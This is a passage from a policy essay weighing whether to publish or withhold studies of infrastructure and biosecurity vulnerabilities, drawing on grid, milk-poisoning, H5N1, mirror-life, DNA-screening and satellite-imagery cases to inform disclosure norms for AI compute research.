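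That outcome was a form of tiered access, and the council's account gives no reason why DHS could not have chosen it in 2008. DHS could withhold the report because it had commissioned it. A US agency may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produced, or that someone produced for it. A committee funded by a foundation and working from public sources could have published the same report without DHS's permission. For a study of AI compute, the review clause in a funding contract may matter more than how much detail the authors choose to include.

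DHS could still use the report while it was classified. According to the foreword, it had already helped the department focus its research on a recovery transformer, a replacement that crews could deploy rapidly if an attack destroyed many large ones. But private companies own more than 90 percent of the American grid, and most of the utilities and state officials who would have to act on the other recommendations could not read them. The presidents of the two academies behind the council regretted the delay and argued that better protective technology needs openness. The findings were five years old when the report was released, so the headline of the National Academies' news release, *Electric Power Grid 'Inherently Vulnerable' to Terrorist Attacks* (2012), already promised an update.

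### The milk paper

Lawrence Wein of Stanford University and his student Yifan Liu modeled how many people might fall ill if terrorists poisoned the American milk supply. They also proposed safeguards and urged the government to require similar ones across the food industry. The journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) planned to publish their paper in late May 2005.

According to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*, Wein discussed the work with the health department, the White House, DHS and the dairy industry in the fall of 2004. A health department official then asked for the paper. Wein sent it, heard nothing, and assumed nobody objected. Shortly before publication, Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the department, asked PNAS to hold the paper, calling it a "road map for terrorists" and objecting that it gave too much detail about potentially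 vulnerable parts of the system.

PNAS waited about a month while Academy officials met with the agencies, then published the paper without substantive changes. Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, wrote in an editorial that he thought a terrorist would learn nothing useful from the paper about how much poison an attack required, and could find everything else of importance on the web. The Academy had also learned in the meetings that dairies had improved their processing since 2001, so the country was possibly safer than the paper estimated. Because many food protection guidelines were voluntary, Alberts saw a benefit in alerting the public and state governments, who could help push for full compliance. Check (2005), in *Bioterror paper gets online*, quotes his broader view that publishing such analysis "can make the nation safer".

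His argument about the web is the weakest of these. Simonson objected to the amount of detail collected in one place, and showing that each fact is available separately does not answer that objection. It also matters who would have to deal with the consequences of a mistake. A spokesman for the health department said that if they were dire, the task would fall to his department and not to the Academy.

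The dairy industry's objections went further. Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association wrote in the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had raised this threat with the industry in 2002, and that companies had been quietly strengthening their defenses ever since. He argued that the danger came from copycats, including misguided or mentally ill Americans, as well as terrorists, and he feared that frightened customers would stop buying milk. But Wein told Check that he had seen "no perceptible move" in industry or government toward treating food as a security matter. Outsiders could not tell who was right because the industry had done its work in private.

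Secrecy also contributed to the error that annoyed the industry most. Detlefsen says the paper overstated how much of the poison would survive processing, because it relied on experiments with other foods. Government research on milk, some of it from the 1950s, suggested that less would survive, but he concedes that none of that research was public. The industry had pointed out flaws to Wein, but he could not check or cite studies he was not allowed to read.

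Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, made a different criticism in the same volume. He argued that Wein had assumed attackers could obtain and use the poison far more easily than the evidence suggested, and that "gross exaggeration" of bioterrorism had influenced American policy. Publication made this criticism possible, too. A confidential version would have given officials the same assumptions, but fewer critics would have seen them.

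PNAS had already given the paper the security review that many journals had promised in 2003 for such work. Elisa Harris, another Maryland analyst, told Check that the dispute showed the promise was not enough and that journals and scientists needed real guidelines. Detlefsen wanted scientists and security officials to vet sensitive papers together. PNAS and the department had no agreed test for settling their disagreement, so the journal decided. The dispute also gave the paper many more readers than it would normally have had. Detlefsen counts more than 500 newspapers that ran the story, although Wein's opinion article in *The New York Times* had described the scenario in May.

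### A Chinese paper on the American grid

In 2009 Jianwei Wang and Lili Rong, of Dalian University of Technology in China, published a study in the journal *Safety Science* of how failures might spread through the American power grid. Nobody asked them to hold it back. On March 10, 2010, Larry Wortzel, a military strategist, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Chinese researchers had published a paper on how to attack a small part of the grid and bring down the rest. *Academic Paper in China Sets Off Alarms in US*, the Benton Institute's summary of a *New York Times* report, says that Wang was surprised to learn that a witness had described him to Congress as a potential cyberwarrior. He told the newspaper that he aimed to protect networks.

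Wortzel replied that the researchers' intention almost did not matter, because the vulnerability was now "out there all over China" (China Digital Times, *Paper in China Sets Off Alarms in U.S*, 2010). He was right that intention is a poor test, since attackers can use a paper whatever its author wanted. But he assumed that the paper described a real vulnerability, and network specialists disputed that it did.

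Wang and Rong used a topological model, which treats a grid as a set of points joined by lines and ignores most of the physics. When a point fails in such a model, its load passes to its neighbors. In a real grid, power divides among all paths according to their electrical properties, so one failure can overload a distant line and leave a neighboring one unaffected.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested whether the simplification matters. They simulated random failures and deliberate attacks on sections of the eastern American grid and on a standard test network, and measured the damage in three ways. The first was the characteristic path length, which is the average number of links on the shortest route between two points:

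$$\ell = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} d_{ij}$$

Here $n$ is the number of points and $d_{ij}$ is the number of links between points $i$ and $j$. The second was connectivity loss, the average share of power plants that a consumer can no longer reach through the network:

$$C = 1 - \left\langle \frac{g_i}{g} \right\rangle$$

where $g$ is the number of plants before the failure, $g_i$ is the number that consumer $i$ can still reach, and the brackets denote an average over consumers. The third was the size of the blackout, which they took from a model that follows the physics as overloaded lines switch off one after another.

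All three measures showed that deliberate attacks do more damage than random failures. They differed on which attacks were worst, and in individual simulations the topological measures were only mildly correlated with the size of the blackout. Hines and colleagues later compared two other topological methods with a simple model of cascading outages and again found that topological models can be misleading. In a University of Vermont news release, Hines complained that some modelers had ignored the physics of "how things actually work". Blumsack, his colleague at Penn State, called Wang and Rong's conclusion about the best targets "a bunch of hooey".

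An attacker who relied on the 2009 paper would therefore probably have chosen poor targets. Accurate analyses are usually more dangerous than inaccurate ones, as the idea of an information hazard implies, but officials who see an alarming title cannot quickly check whether the paper is accurate. Others could check this one because it was public. Analysts of AI compute could easily make a similar mistake, since a diagram of suppliers and customers is simple to draw but leaves out inventories and substitutes.

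### The regulator's confidential study

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the reliability of the American grid. In early 2013 its chairman, Jon Wellinghoff, told staff to identify the grid's most critical points. They used software that simulates power flows and presented the results to him that spring.

FERC's *Second Set of Responses of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, written answers to a senator, describes how the agency handled the study. Staff kept their working files on their own computers or on a drive that only the team could open. After a senior security official and the acting general counsel raised concerns about sensitivity, Wellinghoff decided to treat the study as critical energy infrastructure information (CEII), a protected category. FERC shared parts of it with the facilities' owners under non-disclosure agreements. An Inspector General found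 that Wellinghoff wanted industry and other agencies to have the information so that they could improve security, as quoted in E&E News' *FERC moving to protect 'sensitive' information on the grid*.

In April 2013, while this work was under way, unknown attackers damaged the Metcalf substation in California. No customers lost power, but later extremists treated the unsolved attack as a template. FERC and other agencies briefed utilities and police in 13 cities, and FERC gave owners advice informed by its modeling.

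The wider public learned the details of Metcalf from the press in February 2014, and four senators wrote to FERC about the grid's physical security. Cheryl LaFleur, FERC's acting chairman, preferred to work privately with the industry. In *Acting Chairman Cheryl A. LaFleur Statement* (2014), she described sharing confidential information with owners and state regulators. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *FERC Responds to Senate Inquiry about Physical Grid Security*, she believed this was quicker, more confidential and easier to fit to each site than regulation. Within a month FERC changed course, and on March 7 it gave the industry's standards body 90 days to write a mandatory standard.

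On March 13 *The Wall Street Journal* published findings from the confidential study. It left out the names of the critical sites but gave their number and regions. In April, LaFleur (2014) told a Senate committee in *Testimony of Cheryl A. LaFleur* that the newspaper had been right to withhold the names and "highly irresponsible" to print the rest. Senator Lisa Murkowski called the leak dangerous in a speech, *Sen. Murkowski Calls for DOE IG to Examine Disclosure* (Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, 2014). She said she would consider a new law if the person responsible had broken no rule. She also warned against overreacting, since fencing and watching every part of the grid would cost billions of dollars and achieve little.

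The Energy Department's Inspector General investigated how FERC had handled the study and published *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* in January 2015. According to that report, FERC staff had described the material as highly sensitive but unclassified. The department concluded that FERC had classified it improperly, and the Inspector General found FERC's controls "severely lacking", as the trade publication Utility Dive reported.

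FERC's response also spread some of the information, because its published answers reproduce the senator's questions, which quote the newspaper's findings at length. FERC answered questions about its software and methods separately, "out of an abundance of caution", but its public document names the staff who did the modeling. Past attacks on people connected with AI suggest that publishing names may call for at least as much caution as publishing details of software.

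FERC ordered the security standard six days before the article was published. Reporting on Metcalf and pressure from senators better explain FERC's change of mind, and neither depended on the study's list of critical points. FERC approved the standard in November 2014. It requires grid owners to identify their critical facilities, evaluate the threats to them and carry out protection plans. The standard is public, but owners keep the evidence, including their lists of critical facilities, on their own premises for auditors to inspect, and almost nobody else can read the lists.

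### What the law protects, and from whom

FERC created CEII after the attacks of September 2001. It covers information about the engineering, weaknesses or detailed design of energy infrastructure that could help someone plan an attack. The information must also be exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, and must do more than give a facility's general location. The rules bind FERC's staff and any outsider who signs a non-disclosure agreement to obtain the material. FERC also tells departing employees that it expects them to keep protecting nonpublic information.

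LaFleur asked Congress for a specific FOIA exemption, because uncertainty about disclosure might discourage companies from sharing information with FERC. Congress granted it in December 2015 and ordered sanctions for federal officials who knowingly disclose the exempt information without permission. The law renamed the category critical electric infrastructure information, and a designation lasts up to five years unless FERC renews it. The leak probably strengthened the case for the law, which would make greater secrecy the article's clearest legal consequence.

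A 2002 law created a category called protected critical infrastructure information (PCII) for what companies voluntarily tell the government about their own weaknesses. A company submits the information to what is now CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and asks for protection. If CISA accepts it, the public cannot obtain it through FOIA or state disclosure laws, regulators may not use it against the company, and only trained people who need it may see it. A federal employee who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to a year.

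These regimes control documents and the people who receive them. An engineer who gets a grid map from FERC under an agreement cannot publish it, but an analyst who draws a similar map from permits and satellite images can, because she has made no such agreement. The PCII law explicitly does not limit what third parties lawfully obtain in other ways. The Constitution also limits restrictions on publishing. In a 2001 case, the Supreme Court protected people who had published a lawfully obtained recording on a matter of public concern, even though someone else had made it illegally. These limits are part of why the inquiries after the 2014 article focused on FERC's controls and the source of the leak.

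Independent analysts can still break the law by hacking, stealing trade secrets or publishing certain classified defense information, and they can be sued for breaking a contract. Contracts are the most likely problem for authors who study AI compute. CEII may cover records about the power supply to a data center, and PCII covers information that the operator gives CISA and asks it to protect. An author who signs an agreement to see such records may be unable to publish conclusions that she could have reached without them, and may later have trouble proving which source she used.

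The European Union (EU) has no close equivalent to PCII. Its 2008 directive on critical infrastructure defined sensitive information as facts that someone could use to plan to disrupt or destroy an installation, and required governments to vet the people who handled it. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which replaced it in October 2024, lets authorities exchange confidential information only where necessary and requires them to protect companies' security and commercial interests. A companion cybersecurity directive, NIS2, sets similar limits and covers cloud and data center companies. Under the European Chips Act, the European Commission can ask chip companies for information in a supply crisis but must protect their secrets. All of these rules govern how officials handle information they hold. National secrecy laws may go further, but EU rules restrict analysts who work from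 open sources about as little as American rules do.

The law goes no further, so the last check on publication is usually such an analyst's own judgment. *Protecting Sensitive Information* argues that efforts to encourage restraint fail partly because people mistake them for demands for censorship. The milk dispute partly supports this claim, because officials asked for a delay, the journal agreed, and nobody went to court.

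### Did publication help, and did anyone get hurt?

The strongest evidence that these studies led to repairs comes from findings shared privately. FERC used its confidential modeling to advise grid owners, and DHS used a classified report to direct its transformer research. Both agencies knew whom to tell, and FERC could eventually order a response. Authors writing about AI compute have no such regulator to act on their findings, and many of the companies that would have to respond are abroad, beyond the reach of any one government.

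It is less clear that publication improved security. The FDA had begun to work on milk before Wein and Liu's paper appeared, and continued with guidance and training. Congress did not order rules against deliberate contamination of food until 2011, and the FDA issued them in 2016. The paper may have helped, but nobody can separate its influence from that of the FDA's own analyses, which had raised the same concern. FERC did not order a grid standard until press coverage of a real attack prompted it to, more than a year after the academies' report became public. General warnings may make officials more prepared to act when an incident occurs, though that effect is hard to observe.

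The harm from delay depended on how long it lasted and who could end it. PNAS delayed its paper by about a month. During that time the Academy learned something that made the paper look less dangerous, and the journal kept the final decision. DHS sponsored the grid report, withheld it and judged its own decision to do so, with no deadline. The Metcalf attack happened five months after the report came out. Publication in 2007 would have given utilities more than five years to prepare, though it is unknown whether they would have used the time. Delay can still do a lot of harm when fixes are slow. In the earlier hypothetical example of equipment that stays in service for 15 years and takes four years to fix, defenders get 11 protected years if they hear at once and six if they hear five years late.

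No public account links an attack to any of the four studies, but four cases, like the seven attacks discussed earlier, are too few to offer much reassurance.

The nearest thing to a counterexample is the case of Brandon Russell, the founder of an American neo-Nazi group, whom a jury convicted in 2025 for encouraging a plot against the power grid around Baltimore. According to prosecutors, he shared links to public maps and promoted the idea that a few attacks could make failures spread. Prosecutors did not publicly identify where he got the idea. He could have picked it up from the 2014 article, coverage of Wortzel's testimony, accounts of ordinary blackouts or other extremists. Withholding site names, as the newspaper did, would not have kept the idea from him, but it might have denied him a list of targets chosen by people who understood the grid.

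## What does biosecurity show about prior review and limited access?

Biologists have tried harder than most researchers to settle disputes like the one over the milk paper before an article is ready to print. A skilled laboratory could use some findings about dangerous microbes as soon as they were published, while vaccines and drugs usually take years to develop. Even the Covid-19 vaccines, which were ready in under a year, took much longer to reach poor countries. The compute supply chain has a similar gap between quick attacks and slow remedies, so biology is a better guide than software in this respect.

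Two differences favor more openness about compute than about biology. A microbe can spread around the world from a single release, whereas physical damage to a chip factory doesn't spread, even if customers elsewhere suffer. And a biology experiment can create new knowledge, while most compute analyses assemble published facts. In the earlier formula, the loss $L$ and the share of uplift that is new, $s$, therefore both tend to be larger in biology. A restriction that does more harm than good in biology would probably do so for compute too.

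### Two papers on bird flu

The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004 to advise it on "dual-use" research, which people could use for good or harm. The board can't stop anyone from publishing.

Its hardest case, in 2011, concerned H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had altered the virus so that it spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

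The board's 22 voting members and about two dozen others spent five and a half weeks on the papers, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On November 21 the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but restrict the methods and data. It feared that terrorists would use the details and that more laboratories would take up the work, making an accident more likely, according to Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

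The advice amounted to tiered access, but nobody had a system for deciding who could see the restricted part. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that redacting these papers was impractical, because officials could not build such a system quickly enough and public health agencies needed the results.

Both teams revised their papers, and the board met again on March 29 and 30. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further revision (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), explained in a statement that the board had reversed its position after considering clearer manuscripts, advice from more flu experts, unpublished epidemiological data and security information. Both papers appeared within three months.

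A board should change its advice when the evidence changes, so the reversal alone doesn't show that it was inconsistent. But outsiders could not fully judge the reasons, because some of the evidence was confidential. The vote on Fouchier's paper also shows how much depends on who reviews a draft. An author who had consulted one of the 18 voters at random would have had a one-in-three chance of hearing "don't publish". Even a majority of three voters picked at random would have opposed publication about a quarter of the time:

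$$\frac{\binom{6}{2}\binom{12}{1} + \binom{6}{3}}{\binom{18}{3}} = \frac{200}{816} \approx 0.25$$

An AI researcher who shows a sensitive draft to a few trusted colleagues is relying on a panel of about this size.

The review also came after the experiments were finished and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September. NIH had paid for both studies, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012), from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. American policy has since focused on review before the government pays for an experiment.

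### A license to send a manuscript

The Dutch government held that sending Fouchier's manuscript to a journal in the United States was an export of dual-use technology, which required a permit under a 2009 EU regulation, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *European non-proliferation and disarmament law*. Fouchier at first planned to publish without a permit. A ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines, although it was unclear whether the law covered his paper, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He later applied under protest, and the government granted the permit in April 2012.

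Erasmus challenged the requirement in court anyway. A district court sided with the government in September 2013, and CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar Dutch studies would also need permits. An appeals court annulled that ruling in mid-2015 without deciding whether the government could require a license. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), the court found that Erasmus had no case because it already had its license. The government still considered its approach vindicated.

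This unresolved question could matter for compute, because ASML is also based in the Netherlands and export law covers technical knowledge about controlled machines as well as the machines. EU rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, so an analyst who works from company reports should be exempt. Someone who had obtained unpublished engineering details might not be, even if they meant to warn people. A licensing office is also poorly placed to review a paper, because its staff know which technologies are controlled but have no particular reason to know whether defenders need the information.

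### A warning about something nobody can build

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid et al., 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). The proteins and DNA of all known life have a fixed handedness, like a glove that fits only one hand. Mirror bacteria would be made of the reversed versions, and immune systems might fail to recognize them. The group published a 299-page technical report alongside the paper and wanted a ban on research that could lead to such an organism, as Zimmer (2024) reported in *The New York Times*. Two of its members wrote in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria might be possible in 10 to 30 years.

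The scientists who warned about mirror life did so publicly, although a warning also tells malicious people what to aim for. Other scientists were already working toward mirror cells for peaceful purposes, and silence would not have stopped them. Katarzyna Adamala had been doing such work herself but came to fear irreversible ecological damage, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Mark Davis, another co-author, told Stanford University (2024) that by thinking about mirror life now, "we can prevent that future completely."

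The earlier rule of thumb supports publishing. If the remedy is a decision not to build something, it takes almost no time, and publishing helps if the chance that laboratories and funders respond exceeds the new share of the uplift. That share was probably small, because building a mirror cell would still have taken years of laboratory work. But the rule is somewhat too favorable to publishing here, because a ban in one country would not bind a hostile government.

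The response was fast for this field. Nineteen months later, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. No government has passed a law against the research, and scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

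Compute researchers can also sometimes warn about a vulnerability before it exists. A developer who has announced a data center but hasn't started building can still add a second power connection or split the campus in two. After construction, the same changes may take years. But a developer with signed contracts would have a financial reason to dismiss the warning, while hardly anyone stood to lose money if mirror bacteria were never created.

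### Managed access for a paper on DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., 2025) showed that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software missed them.

The project began in late 2023, when Microsoft researchers were preparing a case study for a workshop. Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, writes in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that they borrowed their approach from software security. They worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organizations and policymakers, and delayed publication until the companies had widely adopted improved software. Several of the paper's authors work for firms that make or use the screening tools, so some of the people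 who could fix the problem were already involved.

After the fix, the team still had to decide how much to publish, so it consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organizations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published to make the work reproducible, while others urged restraint. *Science* published the paper in October 2025, and the sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva.

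Anyone who wants the restricted material must give IBBIS their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides on each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. The material is divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries to working software. The terms provide for releasing the material once the risk subsides and for another organization to take over if IBBIS closes. The team gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to an information hazard. The H5N1 board had no such system in 2011.

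Readers without access can follow the argument and see the overall results, but they can't rerun the analysis on the original data. They can still test a related claim. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) worked with harmless proteins and concluded that current AI tools cannot reliably redesign a protein so that it still works and also escapes screening. The two papers share several authors, so this was not independent confirmation, but the method and test proteins were offered as a benchmark, and other laboratories can safely repeat the work. An author writing about data centers could similarly analyze an invented site, which would let readers check the reasoning without learning anything about a real one.

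The arrangement has weaknesses. IBBIS employs one of the paper's authors, so it is not entirely independent of the people whose data it controls. A request form that asks for an affiliation probably favors established institutions over independent researchers. Restriction may also become routine once a system exists. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), which reported follow-up work this July, again kept its supplementary data private and referred readers to IBBIS. That may well be right for this material, but outsiders cannot check whether it is.

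Other biologists propose limits on only a narrow set of data about pathogens, with open access to nearly everything else and regular government reviews (*Biological data governance in an age of AI*, 2026). *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes tiers of access to the tools themselves, partly because managed access allows oversight of how people use them.

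### American policy since the bird flu dispute

The United States issued its first rules on dual-use research the day before the NSABB reversed itself in March 2012. In 2014 the Obama administration paused some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, and a new framework followed in 2017. Officials then wrote a broader policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025, and universities prepared for it. On May 5 President Trump signed an executive order that told the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more harmful.

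The White House missed its deadline (Reason, 2025) and issued the replacement policy in July 2026, more than ten months late. Earlier rules relied largely on lists of pathogens, but this policy covers any biological agent and defines seven dangerous outcomes. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the consequences for society could be serious. These possible consequences include an information hazard.

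Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal might qualify. If it might, a panel of at least five experts at their institution helps them assess the risks. A single federal body then advises the funding agency, within 90 days if practicable. That body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that deny any danger. Researchers and institutions that violate the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

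The policy is much less strict about publication. It suggests that journals consider extra review for such papers but leaves the decision to them. The funding ban doesn't cover purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country or institution "of concern". Some of the work most like the DNA screening study would therefore be exempt, and its authors would again have to decide for themselves what to withhold.

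Researchers who favor tighter control are also unhappy with the policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control, said the policy could be implemented in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy's purpose was to chill infectious disease research in general. The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) warned that shutting down such broad categories of work would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. An expert quoted in Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another review body would fill and who would choose its members.

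According to 虎嗅网, agencies have paused 40 projects since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, a disease that spreads slowly and that doctors can treat. NIH said in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that flagged projects would stay paused until it had guidance for carrying out the policy. The policy's 120-day deadline for guidance fell in mid-November, and its 180-day deadline falls in January 2027.

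No public measure of the benefit exists to weigh against these drawbacks. An accident or attack that review prevented would leave no trace, so nobody can show whether the rules were worthwhile. Their inconsistency is easier to show, since the government has replaced or suspended them several times in 14 years.

Other countries mostly rely on export law, laboratory safety rules and voluntary guidance. In 2022 the World Health Organization published a non-binding framework for governing dual-use research. Some international work now aims to make it harder for readers to act on a dangerous paper. *Closing the implementation gap* describes a consortium, led by IBBIS, that is trying to align the standards DNA companies use to screen orders. For a data center, the nearest equivalent to this screening is ordinary physical security, which varies in quality from one owner to another.

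### The institutions that compute would need

Biology's rules depend heavily on one funder. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes the agency as the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, so conditions on its grants reach most American universities that study disease. Compute analysts work for think tanks, universities, companies and data vendors, and no single funder supports them all. Foundations that fund AI governance research could require their grantees to have drafts reviewed, but that would not affect a commercial firm like SemiAnalysis, which is funded by subscriptions.

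Journals also have less influence over what is published about compute. The advice on H5N1 delayed the papers because the authors and two journals agreed to wait. Many analyses of chips and data centers appear on their authors' own websites, where the only editor is a colleague who also wants the report published.

Universities have biosafety committees, which check that laboratory work is safe. NIH's draft policy of August 2026 would strengthen these committees and extend NIH's biosafety rules to all biohazards. Their members know about containment and infection, so they could not judge whether publishing a table of cooling equipment would endanger anyone. To judge that, a committee would need people who understand chip factories, power supply and physical security, and who don't work for the companies under study.

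Nobody controls access to sensitive compute research the way IBBIS does for the DNA screening paper's data. A national government could hold the data, but a government that uses chokepoints for export controls has its own interest in what other countries learn about them. The American policy bars federal funding for life science research in countries of concern, whatever the project. A similar rule for access to compute research would prevent Chinese experts from inspecting the evidence behind an AI agreement that China would have to sign.

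The DNA screening model fits studies of weaknesses in a common data center design fairly well. Such a weakness affects a limited number of operators, who could fix it within months and help test the fix. The researchers could then publish the general result and deposit the details with a trusted body. The model fits studies of chokepoints badly, for the same reasons that a software embargo does.

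Compute researchers can follow biology's move toward earlier review without creating a new institution. Before a study starts, the team can decide whether it needs to visit sites, sign confidentiality agreements or find out whose work is done in a building. If it collects this information, someone has to guard it for as long as the building stands.

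## Does hiding locations and satellite images protect facilities, and what does it cost?

Withholding images can deny an attacker fresh information about things that move, such as ships and troops. It does much less to protect a building whose location is already known. The drawbacks are easier to document, and they mainly affect journalists, outside monitors and people who live near the facilities.

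### Planet Labs in the Iran war

Planet Labs photographs most of the world's land about once a day with more than 200 satellites. It normally releases the images within hours, and many newsrooms depend on them. On March 6, 2026, a week into the Iran war, it began delaying new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by 96 hours. A few days later it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases (Arana 2026, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*). The company wanted to stop adversaries from using its images to target allied personnel and civilians. A spokesperson told the trade publication Payload that Planet had consulted experts in government but that no government body had asked for the delay (*Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions*).

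On April 4 Planet gave customers a new reason, saying that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold images of the region voluntarily and indefinitely. Planet applied the restriction retroactively to March 9 and expected it to last until the conflict ended. It would release images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. But its main American competitor, Vantor, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own long-standing limits, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026).

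The word "voluntarily" matters because the American government can also order satellite companies to withhold images. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026), American companies' licenses give the government this power, known as "shutter control". No administration has formally used it. Under rules revised in 2020, an order must cover the smallest area and the shortest period necessary, but a request has no such limits, and a company that depends on government customers may find it hard to refuse. Defense and intelligence customers, some of them foreign, brought in $94.2 million of Planet's revenue of about $127 million in the quarter it reported in June.

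It is unclear whether the restrictions ever ended. On July 5 SatNews, a trade publication, reported that Planet had quietly reopened its Middle East archive, but it quoted no company statement and did not say when this happened. Four days later MigNews (2026), an Israeli news site summarizing a *New York Times* investigation, described the limits as still in force. In November *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarized another *Times* report that the restrictions had spread to wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. Planet may have restored only part of the archive or imposed new limits after reopening it, or SatNews may have been wrong.

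### Did withholding the images protect anyone?

Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted the case for a delay, since nobody wants an adversary to choose targets from commercial images. But he told CJR that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem" and that he was not sure the indefinite hold did. He and Bill Greer, a former project manager at the company now called Vantor, both suspected that embarrassment over what the images had revealed was behind the hold. Neither could show what officials were thinking, and the agencies CJR approached declined to comment or did not reply.

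Lair's argument depends on how quickly an image goes out of date. A ship or a group of soldiers can move far in two weeks, but a data center will be in the same place next year, so a two-week delay does almost nothing to hide its location. The delay could still hide recent changes, such as damage from a strike or newly installed defenses.

CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American vendor, but this is only weak evidence that it hadn't, because Iran would be unlikely to disclose such use and the newest images were unavailable for most of the war. Iran also had other sources. Several news organizations reported that it received targeting data from Russia and images from China, and the *Financial Times* found that it had acquired a Chinese-built satellite in 2024. In May the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with images. Kevin O'Connell, who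 has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China can easily provide its own pictures of the same areas, according to NEWSru.co.il (2026).

The restrictions also began too late to show whether they protect data centers. Iran hit the Amazon sites in the Gulf on March 1, five days before the first delay.

Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, defended the policy in June, saying that critics had misunderstood it. He told investors that core customers still received images immediately and that the hold concerned publication that could put military operations at risk (Altagrove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026)). This argument is reasonable, since a newspaper that buys an image, marks the damage and prints it has done an analyst's work for every reader, including hostile ones. On this account the policy was a form of tiered access, in which governments and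 most businesses kept their access and the press had to ask each time.

### What the public lost

In the first days of the war, news organizations used satellite images to show that the United States had probably carried out a strike on an Iranian school that killed 175 people. The Pentagon initially disputed this. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the facts are still contested. Even the original 96-hour delay covers that period, so the shorter delays that critics preferred would also hinder these checks.

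Reporters found other sources of images. *The Washington Post* assessed the damage Iran had done to American bases using images Iran released, after checking them against older Planet pictures and low-resolution European ones. It counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Other newsrooms bought images from Airbus for a few hundred dollars each or used free data from the European Space Agency.

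Aid groups and researchers also lost access to satellite images, which Abdel-Ghani says they used to investigate possible war crimes, monitor Iran's nuclear program and assess what refugees need. Experts warned that American companies would lose business to Chinese ones, and Altagrove notes that Planet's competitors were already using the hold as a selling point.

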